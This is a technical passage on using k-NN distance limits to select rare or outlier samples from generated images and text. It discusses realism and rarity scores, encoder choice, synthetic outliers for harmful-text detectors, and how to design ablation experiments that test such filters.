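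Han and colleagues found that, among generated human faces, plain, formal portraits scored low and faces with colourful make-up or elaborate hats scored high. Among generated wild animals, most low-scoring images showed typical tigers and most high-scoring ones showed pale lionesses. The score worked less well on uncleaned, unaligned image collections, where even the lowest-scoring pictures were often unclear.

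The value $k = 3$ was chosen because smaller values left more than 30% of generated pictures outside all the balls. Among pictures inside the balls for $k = 3$, larger values of $k$ gave similar rankings.

The choice of encoder mattered more. With VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, many of the highest-scoring faces had colourful face paint. With DINO, which learned without labels, they were faces seen from unusual angles. With CLIP, babies' faces were among the lowest-scoring, while with the other two encoders formal pictures of adults scored lowest. A developer who wants more pictures of a particular rare kind should check that such pictures score high with the chosen encoder.

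These experiments compare generators and datasets. They don't test whether a classifier trained on the high-scoring pictures becomes more accurate.

#### When the balls are too large

Balls in sparse regions are large, so they can contain poor pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this acceptable for measuring precision, since few generated pictures land in those balls, but not for judging single pictures. Their realism score divides the radius of each ball by the picture's distance from its centre and takes the largest ratio, so a score of at least 1 means the picture is inside a ball. A distorted picture 0.5 from the centre of a ball of radius 1.0 would score 2, higher than the 1.25 for a good picture 0.08 from the centre of a ball of radius 0.1.

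They therefore ignore the half of the balls with the largest radii when computing this score. That makes sense for finding realistic pictures, but a search for rare valid ones would miss them, because they lie in the large balls. In the circle example, ignoring the two large balls at the ends leaves the point at 28 degrees outside all the remaining balls.

Rare features and poor quality also tend to occur together. The generated face images with the lowest realism scores often contained hats, microphones or partly hidden faces, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe as difficult for the generator. A strict upper limit will therefore remove many of the rare features that a developer wants, and a loose one will let in more failures.

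One compromise is to require that several balls contain the picture. The density measure counts the balls that contain each generated picture, so one isolated real picture with a huge ball has less influence. Coverage is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) links the introduction of coverage to the original balls' sensitivity to outliers.

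### Filtering generated text

Distance limits could also apply to text, since an encoder can turn a sentence into a feature vector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write outliers for classifiers that detect toxic or harmful text. They then removed invalid, very long, very short, low-quality and repetitive items. None of these filters uses an item's distance from the ID data.

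The outliers worked very well for distant inputs. With a classifier of harmful responses, FPR95 on school mathematics problems was 0%, about the same as with real OOD examples from that dataset. On two groups of harmful responses from categories outside the ID data, FPR95 was 55.78% and 66.38%, compared with 22.00% and 50.56% when Abbas and colleagues trained on real examples from those categories.

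Synthetic text thus fell short mainly on near-OOD inputs, where outliers just outside the ID data should help most. An upper distance limit might narrow the gap by removing samples that are too far from the ID data. A lower limit could widen the gap, because the encoder may place harmful responses from a new category among the ID data, and the filter would then discard the samples that the classifier needs.

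### Testing whether the filter helps

Each part of the two-sided filter has some published support. COMPASS ranks generated samples against held-out distances, Meister and Nguyen show the benefit of an upper limit for valid samples, and the rarity score combines a measure of sparseness with an adaptive upper limit. For outlier detection, the evidence for two limits comes from likelihoods and Mahalanobis distance. The use of two fixed limits on k-NN distance to choose training samples is inferred from these results, so a developer should test it before relying on it.

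A useful test trains the same network on several selections from one pool of generated pictures:

| Selection | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| No generated pictures | Whether generated pictures help at all |
| Random pictures | Whether filtering helps |
| Lower limit only | What the upper limit adds, when compared with both limits |
| Upper limit only | What the lower limit adds, when compared with both limits |
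| Both limits | The effect of the complete filter |

Every selection except the first should contain the same number of pictures, so that the amount of training data can't explain a difference in results. If both limits together leave 1,000 pictures and the lower limit alone leaves 1,400, the developer should draw 1,000 at random from the 1,400. The selections should also have the same number of pictures per intended class, because a distance filter may favour classes whose features are spread out.

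Random selection can be a weak baseline for generating outliers. If most of the pool still shows ID classes, training on randomly selected pictures will make the detector reject valid inputs, and almost any filter will look good by comparison. A fairer baseline is a simple filter that discards every picture the classifier confidently assigns to an ID class. If this filter works equally well, the k-NN distances provide no additional benefit.

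A second encoder should be used to check whether the selected pictures are unusual, as Sehwag and colleagues did with their steered pictures. If the selected pictures all lie above the 95th percentile of distance with the first encoder, but their median is only at the 60th percentile with the second, the filter has mostly found pictures that only the first encoder maps to unusual positions.

The outcomes to measure also depend on the purpose. For outliers, they are FPR95, reported separately for near-OOD and distant inputs, and the share of real but unusual ID pictures that the detector rejects. For rare valid samples, they are classification accuracy on real pictures from sparse regions and overall accuracy, since accuracy could rise on rare pictures but fall on common ones. People or the second encoder should choose the unusual and rare test pictures, so that the test doesn't rely on the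 filter's own measure of rarity.

Each selection needs several training runs, each with a different random seed and a fresh random draw of pictures. If FPR95 varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per selection can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. The five selections then take 25 training runs, which can all draw from the same pool of generated pictures.
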